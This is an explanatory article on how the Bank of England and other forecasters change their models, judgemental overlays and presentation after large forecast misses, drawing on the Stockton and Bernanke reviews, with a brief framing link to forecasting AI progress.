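# What forecasting organizations change after being badly surprised, and what AI forecasters can learn from it

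## What a forecast is made of, and what can change after a surprise

An economic forecast is a numerical prediction about an economy, such as how fast prices will rise next year, how much a country will produce, or how many people will be out of work. Central banks need forecasts because interest rate changes affect prices only after a long and variable delay. Governments use them to plan taxes and spending, and international bodies such as the OECD and the International Monetary Fund publish them for many countries.

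These bodies have made several badly wrong forecasts since 2008, and some have published detailed reviews of what happened. In July 2023 the Bank of England, Britain's central bank, asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to examine its forecasting. Bernanke (2024) published his findings as *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*. He concluded that the Bank's accuracy had deteriorated sharply and that other central banks had done about as badly. People who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence have also been surprised, when AI systems reached measured levels of ability well before they expected. Both groups can then rebuild the method, adjust the forecast by hand or reword the document, and readers of the next forecast often cannot tell which they have done.

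### From data to a published number

Four times a year the Bank of England publishes forecasts of inflation, output growth and unemployment for the next three years. Its staff start with data, but official figures arrive late and statisticians revise many of them, so even the current state of the economy is partly a guess. For the first two quarters of the forecast, the staff rely on statistical models that extrapolate from recent figures and surveys. For the rest, they use a larger model, a set of equations linking spending, wages, prices and interest rates. The Bank's main model of this kind is called COMPASS.

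The equations need inputs from outside, called conditioning assumptions, which forecasters take as given. The Bank takes the future path of interest rates from financial markets, energy prices from futures markets, and taxes and public spending from what the government has announced. A forecast built this way may differ from the forecasters' best guess. In February 2021 observers widely expected the government to renew its furlough scheme, which supported the wages of workers whom firms had sent home. The Bank left the renewal out of its forecast because the government had not yet announced it. The government announced it soon afterwards, and unemployment turned out lower than the Bank had forecast.

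Forecasters then adjust the model's output with a judgemental overlay, an amount they add or subtract without changing the model itself. They have good reasons to do this, since they read surveys, talk to businesses and know which of their equations tend to predict too low. According to Bernanke, no central bank relies entirely on models, and judgement sometimes dominates. He also found that overlays at the Bank accumulate from quarter to quarter, and that staff start each forecast from the previous one. He calls this habit of small successive adjustments incrementalism, and warns that it can delay recognition of a real change in the economy.

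Finally, the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee approves the forecast. The Bank then publishes its main projection, a single path called the central forecast, with some account of the uncertainty around it.

### What an organization can change

The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too low. After a large error, an organization can change any of the following.

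- The parameters, which are the numbers inside the equations. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), a staff review of a decade of errors, describes how staff sped up the response to interest rates in the models they use to compare policies.
- The structure of the model, meaning which variables and equations it contains. Bank staff gave COMPASS a fuller treatment of energy, and the Bank has forecast with that version since February 2025.
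- The conditioning assumptions, such as the source of the future gas price.
- The overlays.
- The stated range of uncertainty.
- The presentation. The Bank once described its forecast as the committee's "best collective judgement". It now publishes projections that a majority of members accept as "reasonable baselines".
- Staffing and process. Bernanke's survey put average experience in role at about three years among staff who feed into the forecast. He urged the Bank to reward people who stay in one subject and to dedicate staff to maintaining the models.

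### Model changes, overlays and cosmetic changes

A model change is a change to the written procedure (its equations, parameters or inputs) that would make it produce a different forecast from the same data. Forecasters can test for one by running the old and new procedures on the same data, with nobody adjusting the results, and comparing the forecasts. Testing on several data sets, including unusual ones, helps because two procedures can agree on one set and differ on another.

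An organization has changed only an overlay if its old and new procedures give the same forecast from every set of data without the amounts people add by hand, but those amounts differ.

A cosmetic change alters wording, format or labels but leaves the procedure as it was, so the same data and overlays still lead to the same published figures.

Often an organization has made none of these changes. Staff run new data through the old procedure and get a new number, which is an ordinary update. A forecast can move a long way between quarters without anyone learning anything about how to forecast. Staffing and process changes also fall outside the three kinds. Hiring a modeller doesn't immediately change any forecast, and any effect would appear in later changes to the model.

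All this requires a written procedure and a record of the overlays. Laura Coroneo, an economist at the University of York, argues in *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) that relying heavily on judgement without thorough documentation risks introducing bias and makes forecasting less transparent. Someone who forecasts from intuition alone has no procedure to rerun, so they cannot show afterwards whether they changed their method or only their answer.

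### Two repairs for one miss

Take a model with a single equation:

next year's inflation = 2 + 0.5 × (this year's inflation − 2)

Suppose the normal level of inflation is 2 per cent, and half of any gap from that level remains the following year. If inflation is 6 per cent this year, the gap is 4 points. Half of that gap is 2 points, so the forecast for next year is 2 + 2 = 4 per cent. If inflation turns out to be 5 per cent, the error is +1 point.

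The forecasters can fix this by keeping the equation and adding an overlay of 1, or by raising 0.5 to 0.75, so that three quarters of the gap remains. Either change would have given exactly 5. The table applies both to other starting points.

| This year's inflation | Original model | Original model plus overlay of 1 | Model with 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.25 |
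| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Adding the overlay means expecting inflation to run a point above the model's forecast, whatever its starting level. Raising the parameter means expecting high inflation to fade slowly, which makes no difference when inflation is already at 2. Both changes fit the miss equally well, and the following year's data would hardly help to choose between them. Inflation is now at 5, and from there the overlay gives a forecast of 4.5 and the higher parameter gives 4.25, a gap too small to detect amid ordinary noise. The forecasts would differ clearly only in a year that starts with inflation well away from 6.

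An overlay of 1 that forecasters keep for ever gives the same numbers as an equation with 3 in place of the first 2, but the two behave differently when nobody intervenes. The rewritten equation adds the extra point automatically, and staff can test and re-estimate it with everything else. The overlay lasts only as long as people go on adding it, perhaps for reasons they no longer remember. Stale judgements concern Bernanke because they can hide a fault in the model, and a continuing need for them may be a symptom of one.

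### Three hard cases

The Federal Reserve sets the width of its uncertainty band by rule. It takes forecasts that various private and government forecasters made over the previous 20 years and computes their root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error. The band is the central figure plus or minus that amount, and under certain assumptions the outcome falls inside it about 70 per cent of the time. The Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2021), using errors from 2000 to 2019, put the band for inflation at ±0.9 percentage points for 2021 and ±1.0 for 2022. By March 2023 the window ran from 2003 to 2022 and included the inflation surge, and the Federal Reserve published ±1.4 for 2023 and ±1.8 for 2024. The later figures are for spring forecasts, which look slightly less far ahead than the earlier winter ones and so should have smaller errors,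 so the comparison if anything understates the widening. The band has since narrowed a little. For the second forecast year it was ±1.7 in the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2025) and ±1.6 in the Federal Reserve (2026) report of July.

The wider band is an ordinary update because the rule did not change. A forecaster who responds to a miss only by widening the band still has the same central forecast. The policymakers record their own view of uncertainty separately. In March 2023, 17 of 18 judged uncertainty about inflation to be above its 20-year norm, but the band was still set by the rule. The Bank of England's committee has been free to widen or narrow its published range by hand, which would be an overlay on the range, though Bernanke found that it rarely did so. The Bank also gave errors from 2020 less weight when it calculated the range. That exception changed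 the rule, so it counts as a model change for the range, though not for the central forecast.

A new energy-price assumption can be a model change or an update. In August 2022, with gas prices at record levels, the Bank assumed in its central forecast that energy prices would stay high. From November it went back to taking the path from futures prices. This was a model change, because the two assumptions lead to different forecasts from the same data and the definition counts inputs as part of the procedure. It was a narrow one, because it did not alter the equations that turn gas prices into inflation. If the Bank had kept its August rule and only entered November's gas prices, that would have been an update. If staff had lowered the gas path by hand for one quarter, without a rule, that would have been an overlay on an input.

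A scenario is a projection of what would follow from stated assumptions, and it isn't presented as the most likely outcome. Alongside its August 2022 forecast, the Bank published a scenario in which energy prices fell back in line with futures. This was a cosmetic change to the forecast, because the central forecast and the procedure behind it stayed the same. Scenarios can still inform decisions, and Bernanke wants the Bank to publish more of them. Coroneo is more guarded, because somebody has to choose which scenarios to publish and the omitted ones may matter. The Bank didn't change its model until November, when it adopted the scenario's energy price assumption in its central forecast.

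### What a miss is evidence of

One miss is weak evidence of a bad model, because a war or pandemic, a failed conditioning assumption, a mistaken overlay or a revision to the data can also cause it. Suppose the one-equation model above is exactly right, and unforeseeable events typically push inflation about one point off its path each year (a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1). An error of at least a point in either direction will then occur about one year in three. Forecasters who responded by raising the 0.5 to 0.75 would make a good model worse. To narrow down the cause of a miss, Bernanke suggests rebuilding the old forecast with the true values of the conditioning assumptions. Any remaining error must come from something else, such as the equations, the overlays or shocks outside the assumptions.

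With a longer record, statistics can help. Abiry, Hurley and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from forecast errors*, describe the Bank's approach, and the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Methodology* sets out the measures. Accuracy is the size of the errors, which the RMSE captures. For the Bank's inflation forecasts one year ahead it was 0.6 points in 2015–19 and 3.7 in 2022–25. Since errors grow in turbulent times whatever the method, evaluators also compare forecasts with a simple benchmark that faced the same events. Bias is the average error with its sign kept: errors of +3 and −3 mean poor accuracy and no bias. Efficiency is the use that forecasters made of the information they had. A common test fits the line

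outcome = α + β × forecast

to past results. For an efficient forecast α is 0 and β is 1, which means that nobody could have improved it by adding a constant or by scaling it up or down.

Testing for efficiency can reveal whether a model is always too low or has the wrong parameter, which a single miss can't. Suppose forecasters use the original model in three years that start with inflation at 10, 6 and 2. If the model is always a point too low, the errors are 1, 1 and 1. If the right parameter is 0.75, they are 2, 1 and 0. The bias is 1 in both cases, but the line fitted to outcomes against forecasts differs. It has α = 1 and β = 1 in the first case, and α = −1 and β = 1.5 in the second. A slope above 1 indicates that the forecasts moved too little, which suggests the parameter is wrong.

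Repeated misses in the same direction are stronger evidence of a flawed model than a single miss. If errors were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, five in a row would have the same sign about one time in sixteen, and eight in a row less than one time in a hundred. Bernanke regards a long one-sided run as a particularly strong signal that forecasters should rethink their model.

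Real errors are not independent, though. Two-year forecasts made three months apart cover mostly the same events, so one shock causes errors in several forecasts in a row. Coroneo found that, in the Bank's inflation forecasts of 2019–23, the correlation between one quarter's error and the next was 0.93 at eight quarters ahead, compared with 0.35 at one quarter ahead. Eight consecutive misses at the longer horizon may therefore reflect little more than one event. An average can also mislead. The Bank's one-year forecasts in those years were too low by 1.36 points on average, but the median error was −0.20, so a few very large misses produced the bias.

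Shocks can also push inflation mostly in one direction for a while. In 2022–25 the Bank underpredicted inflation two years ahead by 3.9 percentage points on average, as did a simple model that predicts inflation only from its own past values. This suggests that the shocks mattered more than any flaw specific to the Bank's equations. The equations may still have been at fault, because both methods may have predicted too fast a return to inflation's old level.

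Short-horizon errors overlap least, so they are the better place to look for a run of errors in the same direction. In *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) attribute the Bank's errors to slow reactions as well as unpredictable shocks. They show that a trend break, a lasting change in the rate at which a series grows, can be estimated from successive one-step-ahead errors that are large, growing and of the same sign. Statisticians have formal tests for such breaks, and for level shifts, in which a series jumps once and then moves as before.

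## The Bank of England after the 2008 crisis

In August 2010, nearly two years after the worst of the banking crisis, the Bank of England's central forecast was that growth would pick up to a little above its pre-crisis average and inflation would fall below the 2 per cent target by 2012. Growth instead averaged about 1 per cent a year, and by mid-2013 output was almost 7 per cent below the forecast. Inflation climbed to about 5 per cent in the third quarter of 2011, and over the three years it ran about one and a half points a year above the forecast. Three Bank economists studied this forecast, which was typical of those the Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) published around then, in *Understanding the MPC's forecast performance since mid-2010* (Hackworth, Radia and Roberts, 2013).

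For years after the crisis began, the Bank's forecasts were usually too high for growth and too low for inflation. The Bank publishes its forecasts as fan charts, which show a range of outcomes and how likely the committee thinks each one is. If the charts are right, outcomes should land in the upper and lower halves about equally often, and before the crisis they roughly did. From the third quarter of 2007, four fifths of growth outcomes landed in the lower half of the chart published a year earlier, and four fifths of inflation outcomes landed in the upper half.

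Many of the staff's assumptions turned out to be too optimistic. In the table, credit spreads are the differences between the interest rates banks charge or pay their customers and a reference rate.

| Change from early 2010 to mid-2013 | Staff projection, August 2010 | Estimate, November 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| World trade, weighted by UK exports | +24.1% | +14.6% |
| Credit spreads | −1.75 points | −0.20 points |
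| Import prices, excluding fuel | +0.2% | +3.9% |
| Oil price in sterling | +13% | +36% |
| Output per hour worked | +10.4% | −1.2% |

Some of this came from wrong conditioning assumptions. Oil and gas cost more than futures prices had implied, and the direct effect of higher energy prices added about half a point a year to inflation. Other import prices added about three quarters of a point, and part of that was the Bank's own mistake. Staff knew that import prices had risen by mid-2010, after sterling's sharp fall in 2007–08, but they underestimated how much of the rise would feed through to shop prices. That accounted for about a third of a point a year. They then raised their estimates of the import content of consumer prices and of the share of import costs that firms pass on. This is a model change if staff apply the new estimates every quarter, but Hackworth and colleagues call it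 a change in judgement, which may mean an overlay.

The Bank's growth forecast was probably further off than it looks, because growth would have been even lower without the extra help the Bank gave the economy. After August 2010 it bought another £175 billion of assets and held its interest rate at 0.5 per cent, although markets had expected the rate to rise to 2 per cent.

### Stockton's review

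In May 2012 the Bank's governing board, the Court, commissioned three outside reviews. David Stockton, a former director of research and statistics at the US Federal Reserve, conducted the one on forecasting and reported that autumn. *Evaluating forecast performance* (2015), by the Bank's Independent Evaluation Office, later summarized how he measured the errors. He compared outcomes with the fan charts, and the size and average of the committee's errors with those of outside forecasters. He also compared growth in the United States and the euro area with the forecasts of their own central banks.

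Stockton concluded that the Bank's forecasts had become noticeably worse since the crisis and were marginally worse than the average outsider's. The gap with outsiders depends on the comparison. Nearly all forecasters had made the same mistake, and Hackworth and colleagues found that the Bank's one-year forecasts of growth and inflation were as accurate as the typical outsider's. The average of the outsiders' growth forecasts was more accurate than the Bank's, but it was also more accurate than all but three of the individual outsiders' forecasts, because opposite errors cancel.

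The Bank blamed the errors on a crisis that did more lasting damage than expected and on price shocks from abroad. Stockton found this broadly persuasive but doubted that it fully explained why errors were so often followed by errors of the same sign. He suggested that the Bank might have had a string of bad luck, that the forecast process might be adding inertia, or that the paradigm behind the forecasts might be faulty. Bad luck would require no change, but inertia would require building each forecast differently, and a faulty paradigm would require changing the model. Stockton judged the process and the tools fundamentally sound and offered 21 options for improving them.

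Ben Broadbent, then an external member of the committee, made the case for luck in a speech, *Forecast errors* (Broadbent, 2013). He imagined a quantity that depends on something forecasters can see plus noise that they can't:

Y = βX + noise

In a simple example, one forecaster knows the true β and another uses twice that number. If the predictable part and the noise are equally large, the forecaster with the wrong model still makes the smaller error about one time in three, and nine or ten observations give a better than even chance of telling the two apart. Forecasters of British growth are harder to tell apart, because the unpredicted part of growth is nearly twice as large as the part they anticipate. When the noise is twice as large as the predictable part, the wrong model makes the smaller error more than 40 per cent of the time, and identifying it takes about 30 observations. Broadbent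 had fifteen years of comparable forecasts from 20 organizations. Of the 190 pairs, 10 showed a statistically significant difference in accuracy, about as many as chance alone would produce.

Broadbent was defending forecasts that he had helped to make, and his simulation does not address Stockton's main complaint. He gave X an average of zero, so his bad model errs upwards as often as downwards, whereas the Bank's errors after 2007 had a persistent bias. He says in a footnote that a model with such a bias would be detected sooner. His arithmetic is a good reason not to rank forecasters on a few years of accuracy, but a much weaker reason to dismiss a long run of errors in one direction, even though overlapping forecasts make such a run less informative than it looks.

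### What the Bank accepted

The Bank of England (2013) responded to every option in March 2013. It had already carried out or would immediately carry out four, accepted nine that needed planning, marked four for further study and declined four. The table groups the most important ones.

| Stockton's option | The Bank's answer | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Put more financial detail into the forecast and its models | Accepted: a paper and a seminar on COMPASS, and use of briefing prepared for the Bank's financial stability committee | No change to the equations |
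| Compare outcomes with forecasts more systematically | Accepted | Process |
| Give specialist staff more influence and keep people in post longer | Accepted | Staffing and process |
| Produce a separate staff forecast before the committee's own | Declined | None |
| Ask members for their own forecasts and publish a summary; publish a vote on the forecast | Declined | None |
| Forecast further ahead than three years | Further study, with discussion outside the forecast round | None |
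| Publish alternative scenarios | Accepted | Cosmetic, for the central forecast |
| Explain the agreed forecast in more detail, redesign the fan charts and release the data behind them sooner | Accepted or already under way | Cosmetic |

None of the 21 options led directly to a model change. Only the option on financial detail involved adding anything to the models, and the Bank marked it as accepted. In the promised paper, published in May 2013, the staff explained why they had left a financial sector out of the main model.

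The Bank declined to produce a separate staff forecast because two forecasts might confuse the public. Instead, it offered to let expert staff challenge the committee more. This met part of Stockton's aim, since he had wanted a more assertive and experienced staff. But a staff forecast would have left a record that anyone could later compare with the committee's version, to measure whether the members' judgements had improved the forecast or made it worse. The Bank also refused to collect or publish individual members' forecasts, arguing that the committee's collective view already took full account of them and that differences between members were relatively small.

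Better evaluation of errors was probably the most useful proposal the Bank accepted, because it could lead to model changes later. One result was the study by Hackworth and colleagues. The Bank also acted quickly on other promises. The committee began publishing a fan chart for unemployment in August 2013, and from February 2014 the Bank published staff projections for more variables. Readers could now see more of the forecast, but the Bank still produced it the same way. Keeping staff in post proved harder, and Bernanke was still urging it eleven years later.

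### COMPASS

The Bank had replaced its main model a few months before the Court called in Stockton. COMPASS first supported the published forecast in November 2011, taking over from the Bank of England Quarterly Model (BEQM), which had been in use since 2003. *The Bank of England's forecasting platform* (Burgess, Fernandez-Corugedo and colleagues, 2013) describes COMPASS as smaller and simpler than its predecessors, so that staff could run and explain it more easily. Staff also use a suite of more than 50 other models to check the forecast and fill gaps.

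COMPASS is a New Keynesian dynamic stochastic general equilibrium model. "General equilibrium" means that it covers the whole economy, including households, firms, the government, the central bank and the rest of the world. Its equations come from assuming that households and firms make the best choices they can, given what they expect to happen. "Stochastic" means that random shocks hit the economy, and "New Keynesian" means that prices and wages adjust slowly, which is why interest rates can affect output for a while. The staff estimated the model in 2013 on 15 data series, including output, consumption, wages, trade, inflation and the Bank's interest rate, and the number had risen to 18 by the time of Bernanke's review.

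Without shocks, everything in the model grows along a steady path. A shock pushes the economy off that path, and it drifts back at a speed that depends on how persistent the shock is and how slowly prices and spending adjust. Inflation follows an equation of roughly this form, with each inflation term measured as a gap from its long-run value:

inflation this quarter = a × last quarter's inflation + b × inflation expected next quarter + c × firms' costs + a random shock

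The numbers a and b add up to about 1. If firms ignore past inflation when they set prices, a is 0 and all the weight is on expected inflation. By default, people in the model expect exactly what the model forecasts if no further shocks arrive. The model's central bank raises interest rates when inflation is above target, and long-run expectations stay fixed at 2 per cent. So forecast inflation always returns to 2 per cent, and people's belief that it will do so helps to bring it down. This amounts to permanently fixing the 2 in the one-equation model used earlier, so data can change how fast forecast inflation returns but not the level it returns to.

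Burgess and colleagues estimated that speed using data from 1993 to 2007. They started in 1993 to avoid earlier changes in how Britain ran monetary policy. They stopped before the crisis so that it would not affect the model disproportionately, and because the newest figures were more likely to be revised. Both reasons are reasonable, but they meant that the forecasting model adopted after the financial crisis used an estimate of how quickly shocks fade that came from years without such a crisis.

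COMPASS also leaves out a good deal by design. It has no energy sector or sales tax, and it is poorly suited to analysing changes in taxes and spending. Its most striking omission is banks. Staff can enter a credit squeeze by hand, as a shock to the gap between the safe interest rate and the rate households face, but the model cannot generate one from bank losses.

Timing is part of the explanation. The Bank decided to build a new forecasting platform before the crisis, because computers and estimation methods had improved and other central banks were building similar models. But most of the work took place between autumn 2009 and the end of 2011, when the crisis had already made the importance of banks clear. Burgess and colleagues say they considered including a financial sector and judged that the benefits would not justify the extra complexity, though they might change their minds as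 research advanced. Their broader argument is that every model is wrong, and that staff can more easily find and correct the errors in a small one.

The Bank also had no agreed theory of how tighter credit affects output to build into its main model. Hackworth and colleagues used three methods to estimate how much output Britain had lost by mid-2013 because credit stayed tighter than expected. The Bank's central method treated higher loan rates much like a rise in the official interest rate and gave almost 1 per cent. A statistical model of lending gave about 2 per cent. A model of banks lending to companies gave about half a per cent at its peak, partly because it left out households. Choosing any one of these for the main model would have built a disputed estimate into every forecast.

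So staff dealt with credit outside COMPASS. They identified the missing mechanism, used another model to estimate its size, and added the result to the forecast as an overlay. This approach is defensible only as long as staff maintain the other models and remember to use them. Bernanke later found that the Bank had invested too little in those models.

Overlays did help in the short run. *How did the Bank's forecasts perform before, during and after the crisis?* (2015), a post on the Bank's staff blog, Bank Underground, compared the committee's published forecasts with those from a set of statistical models and a version of COMPASS with little judgement in it. The post found that all of them did badly during the crisis, but that judgement and outside information improved on the models up to about a year ahead. Beyond a year, COMPASS did better on inflation and the statistical models did better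 on growth, although some of the differences could have been chance. That makes sense, since surveys and conversations with firms reveal more about the next few months than about two years out.

### The 2015 evaluation

The Bank set up its Independent Evaluation Office in 2014, and the Court soon asked it for a better way to judge the forecasts. The office examined the Bank's forecasts of 11 variables from 1997 to 2014, at horizons of up to two years, and compared them with those from simple statistical rules, private forecasters and four other central banks.

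The office found no statistically significant bias in the forecasts of growth or inflation. This does not rebut Stockton, because the two measured different things. The office's tests covered 17 years, and before the crisis growth had tended to be slightly above forecast, which offset some of the later misses. Its main tests also left out 2008 and 2009, though including them made little difference. The choice of data mattered more. The office compared the growth forecasts with figures that statisticians had since revised. Against early official figures, the forecasts were significantly too high. The Bank's habit of allowing for future revisions probably explains why the results differed.

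The efficiency tests also showed that growth errors at two years ahead were related to earlier errors and to data the forecasters already had. Two-year growth forecasts clustered around 3 per cent, roughly the average from 1997 to 2007, regardless of conditions at the time. Inflation forecasts clustered at the target or a little below it. The office cautiously interpreted its results as a sign that the forecasters tended to assume shocks fade too fast. This is the same mistake as using 0.5 in the one-equation model when the right number is 0.75.

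The clustering of inflation forecasts near the target is weaker evidence of forecasting error than the clustering of growth forecasts near the old average. The committee's job is to bring inflation back to 2 per cent, so forecasting a miss two years out would amount to announcing that its policy was wrong. Kanngiesser and Willems (2024), in *Forecast accuracy and efficiency at the Bank of England*, suggest that members may have had unspoken limits on how far from target their published forecasts could be. Growth forecasts are not under this pressure, so their clustering looks like a plain forecasting error.

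Unemployment forecasts did worst. They were too high on average and less accurate than assuming no change, mostly because of large errors before 2001. The fan charts also seemed to have given too little probability to very low growth and very high inflation, particularly since 2007.

The office said it was too soon to tell whether the Bank's forecasting had improved since Stockton's review, because the newest two-year forecasts it could score dated from 2012, before the Bank had responded to him. It still urged the Bank to use statistical models more, monitor its errors more systematically, and question conventions such as its assumptions about how quickly shocks unwind.

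*The Monetary Policy Committee’s response to the Independent Evaluation Office evaluation* (Bank of England, November 2015) promised regular statistical tests for bias and inefficiency, with the results going to the Court. This process change came late, more than two years after the Bank accepted Stockton's call for more systematic evaluation. The committee also promised clearer guidance to other parts of the Bank on how closely it had checked each forecast, a cosmetic change that does not affect the forecast numbers. It had already begun periodic "stocktakes" of slow-moving matters such as how much the economy can produce. When members choose a new figure for productive capacity as a result of a stocktake, without a rule that generates it, they are making an overlay on an input.

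The promise to expand the suite of statistical models could have become a model change if the committee had adopted a fixed rule for combining their forecasts with those of COMPASS. The committee chose to weigh them case by case, reasoning that statistical models often forecast better but cannot show what a change in interest rates would do. That is a good reason to keep COMPASS for policy questions. It is a less convincing reason to reject a fixed weight in the published forecast, though a blended number would have lacked the economic explanation that the committee wants with each forecast. None of the new commitments altered how quickly shocks fade in COMPASS.

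Kanngiesser and Willems looked at forecasts from November 2011, when the Bank introduced COMPASS, to the end of 2024, and found that the Bank still tended to over-predict growth. Simple statistical models that used only past growth could forecast growth more accurately than the Bank.

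## The Bank of England after the 2021–22 inflation

In August 2021 the Bank of England forecast that inflation would peak at 4 per cent at the end of the year and fall back to the 2 per cent target by the end of 2023. Inflation reached 11.1 per cent in October 2022. It averaged 10.8 per cent over the last three months of 2022, 8.2 points above the forecast, and did not return close to the forecast path until mid-2024.

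Bernanke reviewed the Bank's forecasting and reported in April 2024. He wanted staff to identify and explain their own errors, and they did so in the Bank's first *Forecast Evaluation Report*, in January 2026.

### Bernanke's diagnosis

Bernanke did not think the Bank had forecast unusually badly by the standards of its peers. He compared its one-year inflation forecasts with those of five other central banks from spring 2021 to autumn 2023. The Bank's typical error (RMSE) was 4.6 percentage points. The central banks of Sweden and the euro area did slightly worse, at about 5 points, while those of New Zealand (4.2), Norway (3.6) and Canada (3.1) did better. The average private forecast of British inflation was almost exactly as inaccurate as the Bank's, and the two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.97. Bernanke thought unusually large errors were probably inevitable after the pandemic,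 the war in Ukraine and the disruption of supply chains.

He was much more critical of how the Bank produced its forecasts. The committee itself had asked staff to build each forecast on the last, and its members added to the manual adjustments that accumulated on top of the models. In 2023, for example, members believed that high inflation was pushing up wages more strongly and for longer than the models allowed, so they raised the forecasts for both inflation and wages.

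By then COMPASS was the Bank's main model in little more than name. Its forecasts returned the economy to normal too quickly, and it left out some of the ways interest rates affect spending, so staff had stopped using it to predict the effects of rate changes. They used a more detailed model of households, companies and banks for that, and smaller models and judgement for much of the rest. COMPASS mainly combined the results and kept the accounts consistent. Because the Bank had neither repaired nor replaced COMPASS, its forecast errors were hard to learn from. When a forecast consists largely of adjustments, staff can learn little from a miss about the model's equations, and they have no obvious point at which to rewrite them.

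Bernanke considered the software and the upkeep of the models the most serious problem. Staff copied results from one model to another by hand, and did not regularly re-estimate or stress test many of the models. Producing the next forecast left them little time for maintenance, and the lack of maintenance slowed each forecast. It also made it harder to run alternative scenarios or work out which judgement had caused which error. The Bank was already upgrading its data system, but Bernanke wanted it to also replace or thoroughly rebuild COMPASS.

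He also suggested a test for groupthink. If most of the errors came from unpredictable events such as a jump in energy prices, groupthink was probably not the problem. If they came from a persistent failure to correct known faults, the Bank needed to listen to other views.

### Which faults had come back

Bernanke's list overlaps a good deal with the findings of David Stockton's 2012 review of the forecasts and with the Bank's own studies from around that time.

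| Fault | After the 2008 crisis | After the 2021–22 inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts change too slowly | Stockton suspected inertia in the process | Bernanke found that staff built each forecast on the last |
| The economy returns to normal too quickly | Bank evaluators suspected this in 2015 | Bernanke found it in COMPASS |
| Import costs affect shop prices more than expected | Staff underestimated the effect in 2010 | Staff underestimated it in 2021 |
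| Staff change jobs too often | Stockton wanted longer tenures | Staff averaged about three years in a role |
| Reviews of errors are unsystematic | Stockton asked for better ones | Bernanke asked again |

Most of these faults had persisted. The Bank had agreed with Stockton about tenures and error reviews, and in 2015 it promised regular tests for bias, but Bernanke still saw much to improve in both areas. The import price fault most clearly returned, because staff had raised their estimates of the effect of import prices after the earlier miss.

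Bernanke's finding that the Bank had neglected its software and models was new. Stockton had judged the Bank's tools fundamentally sound, less than a year after COMPASS came into use. Bernanke reviewed the same model after more than a decade of patches.

### Splitting the error

Bank staff estimated how much energy prices contributed to the forecast miss by replacing the energy prices in the August 2021 forecast with the actual ones and running the result through a model. The Bank had taken its gas price from futures markets, and its price for the third quarter of 2022 was 77 per cent below the actual one. Using the actual energy prices raised forecast inflation in late 2022 by about 4 percentage points, half of the miss.

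They did something similar for the prices that foreign exporters charge, which had jumped as economies reopened after the pandemic and goods ran short. Staff had forecast these prices too low and had assumed that increases would reach British shops slowly and only in part. In 2021–23 the increases arrived faster and more fully.

| Part of the 8.2-point miss | Size in points | Where the error lay |
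|---|---|---|
| Energy prices | about 4 | Conditioning assumption |
| Export prices higher than forecast | nearly 1 | Staff forecast of an input |
| Export prices affecting British inflation more than usual | about 2 | Parameters of the models |
| Everything else, on balance | a little over 1 | Mixed |

The last row shows what remained after higher interest rates had pulled inflation down. In August 2021 markets expected the Bank to raise its rate by 0.45 percentage points, but it eventually raised it by 5.15.

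The Bank counts both export price rows as global factors, which is fair for the first. The second is a mistake about Britain, since it concerns how strongly British prices respond to a given rise in costs abroad. Staff reasonably explain that almost every firm faced higher costs at once, some products were scarce, and strong demand let firms pass on more of the increase than usual. The Bank's main models are linear, so a shock twice as large has exactly twice the effect, and they cannot show firms behaving differently when costs rise very fast. The error is still a failure of the models, and it accounts for about a quarter of the peak miss.

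Staff calculated the 4-point energy figure with the 2025 version of COMPASS, which handles energy better than the version in use in 2021. The figure therefore shows what the Bank could have predicted with perfect knowledge of energy prices and a model it did not yet have.

### The misses that energy does not explain

The more worrying errors were in forecasts for the period after inflation peaked. On average, two-year forecasts made since August 2021 were too low by nearly 2 percentage points for inflation and nearly 3 for wage growth. The inflation error is smaller than the 3.9 points for 2022–25 because it covers only dates after the peak.

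Staff again replaced the conditioning assumptions in the models of the time with actual outcomes, but this explained very little of the forecast errors. Energy prices fell faster than the Bank had assumed in its forecasts of November 2021 to August 2022. On its own, this should have left inflation below forecast two years later, but inflation was above forecast. Export prices explain part of the gap, about half a percentage point on average for forecasts made up to May 2023, because staff had expected them to fall further and for longer than they did.

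Staff think much of the rest came from second-round effects. When prices rise, people expect more inflation, workers win higher pay to make up for lost purchasing power, and firms raise prices again to cover the wage bill. To measure this, staff used a model that Bernanke built with the economist Olivier Blanchard and that Haskel, Martin and Brandt applied to Britain. They ran it with and without the link from prices to wages, and inflation in late 2023 was nearly 1 percentage point higher with the link. The Bank also accepts that workers and firms may have changed their behaviour more permanently.

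Research by Kanngiesser and Willems suggests the same. They asked whether a correctly forecast movement in one variable tends to coincide with errors in another. If inflation tends to come in above forecast whenever staff rightly expect wages to rise, the forecasts give wages too small an effect on inflation. They found this pattern in forecasts two and three years ahead, and a similar one for low unemployment. The Bank treats these results as only indicative because they are sensitive to the choice of years and a third factor could produce the same pattern.

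By Bernanke's test, the results are mixed. Energy prices could explain half of the peak error, and independent thinking at the Bank would not have predicted them. But the later errors were in wages and inflation, where the Bank had suspected for years that its models made shocks fade too fast. The evidence is thin because only nine two-year forecasts from this period had come due, and they overlap heavily.

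Growth exceeded the Bank's forecasts by about half a percentage point a year on average. Most of the misses at the two-year horizon came from the conditioning assumptions, because energy became cheaper and the government borrowed more than the Bank had assumed. Staff also concluded that high energy prices reduce output less than they had thought, partly because households and firms had become better at using less energy.

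### Would anyone else have done better?

The Bank's main defence is that other forecasts were no more accurate. Staff compared a decade of its published forecasts with those from three models, which used only the data available at the time, and with those of the average outside forecaster. The table shows each alternative's typical inflation error divided by the Bank's, so a number above 1 means the Bank was more accurate.

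| Rival forecast of inflation | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model using only past inflation | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Statistical model with 20 variables | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2025 version of COMPASS, without overlays | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Average outside forecaster | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The Bank's growth forecasts were also competitive, but for unemployment, a simple model using only past unemployment had one-year-ahead errors a fifth smaller than the Bank's.

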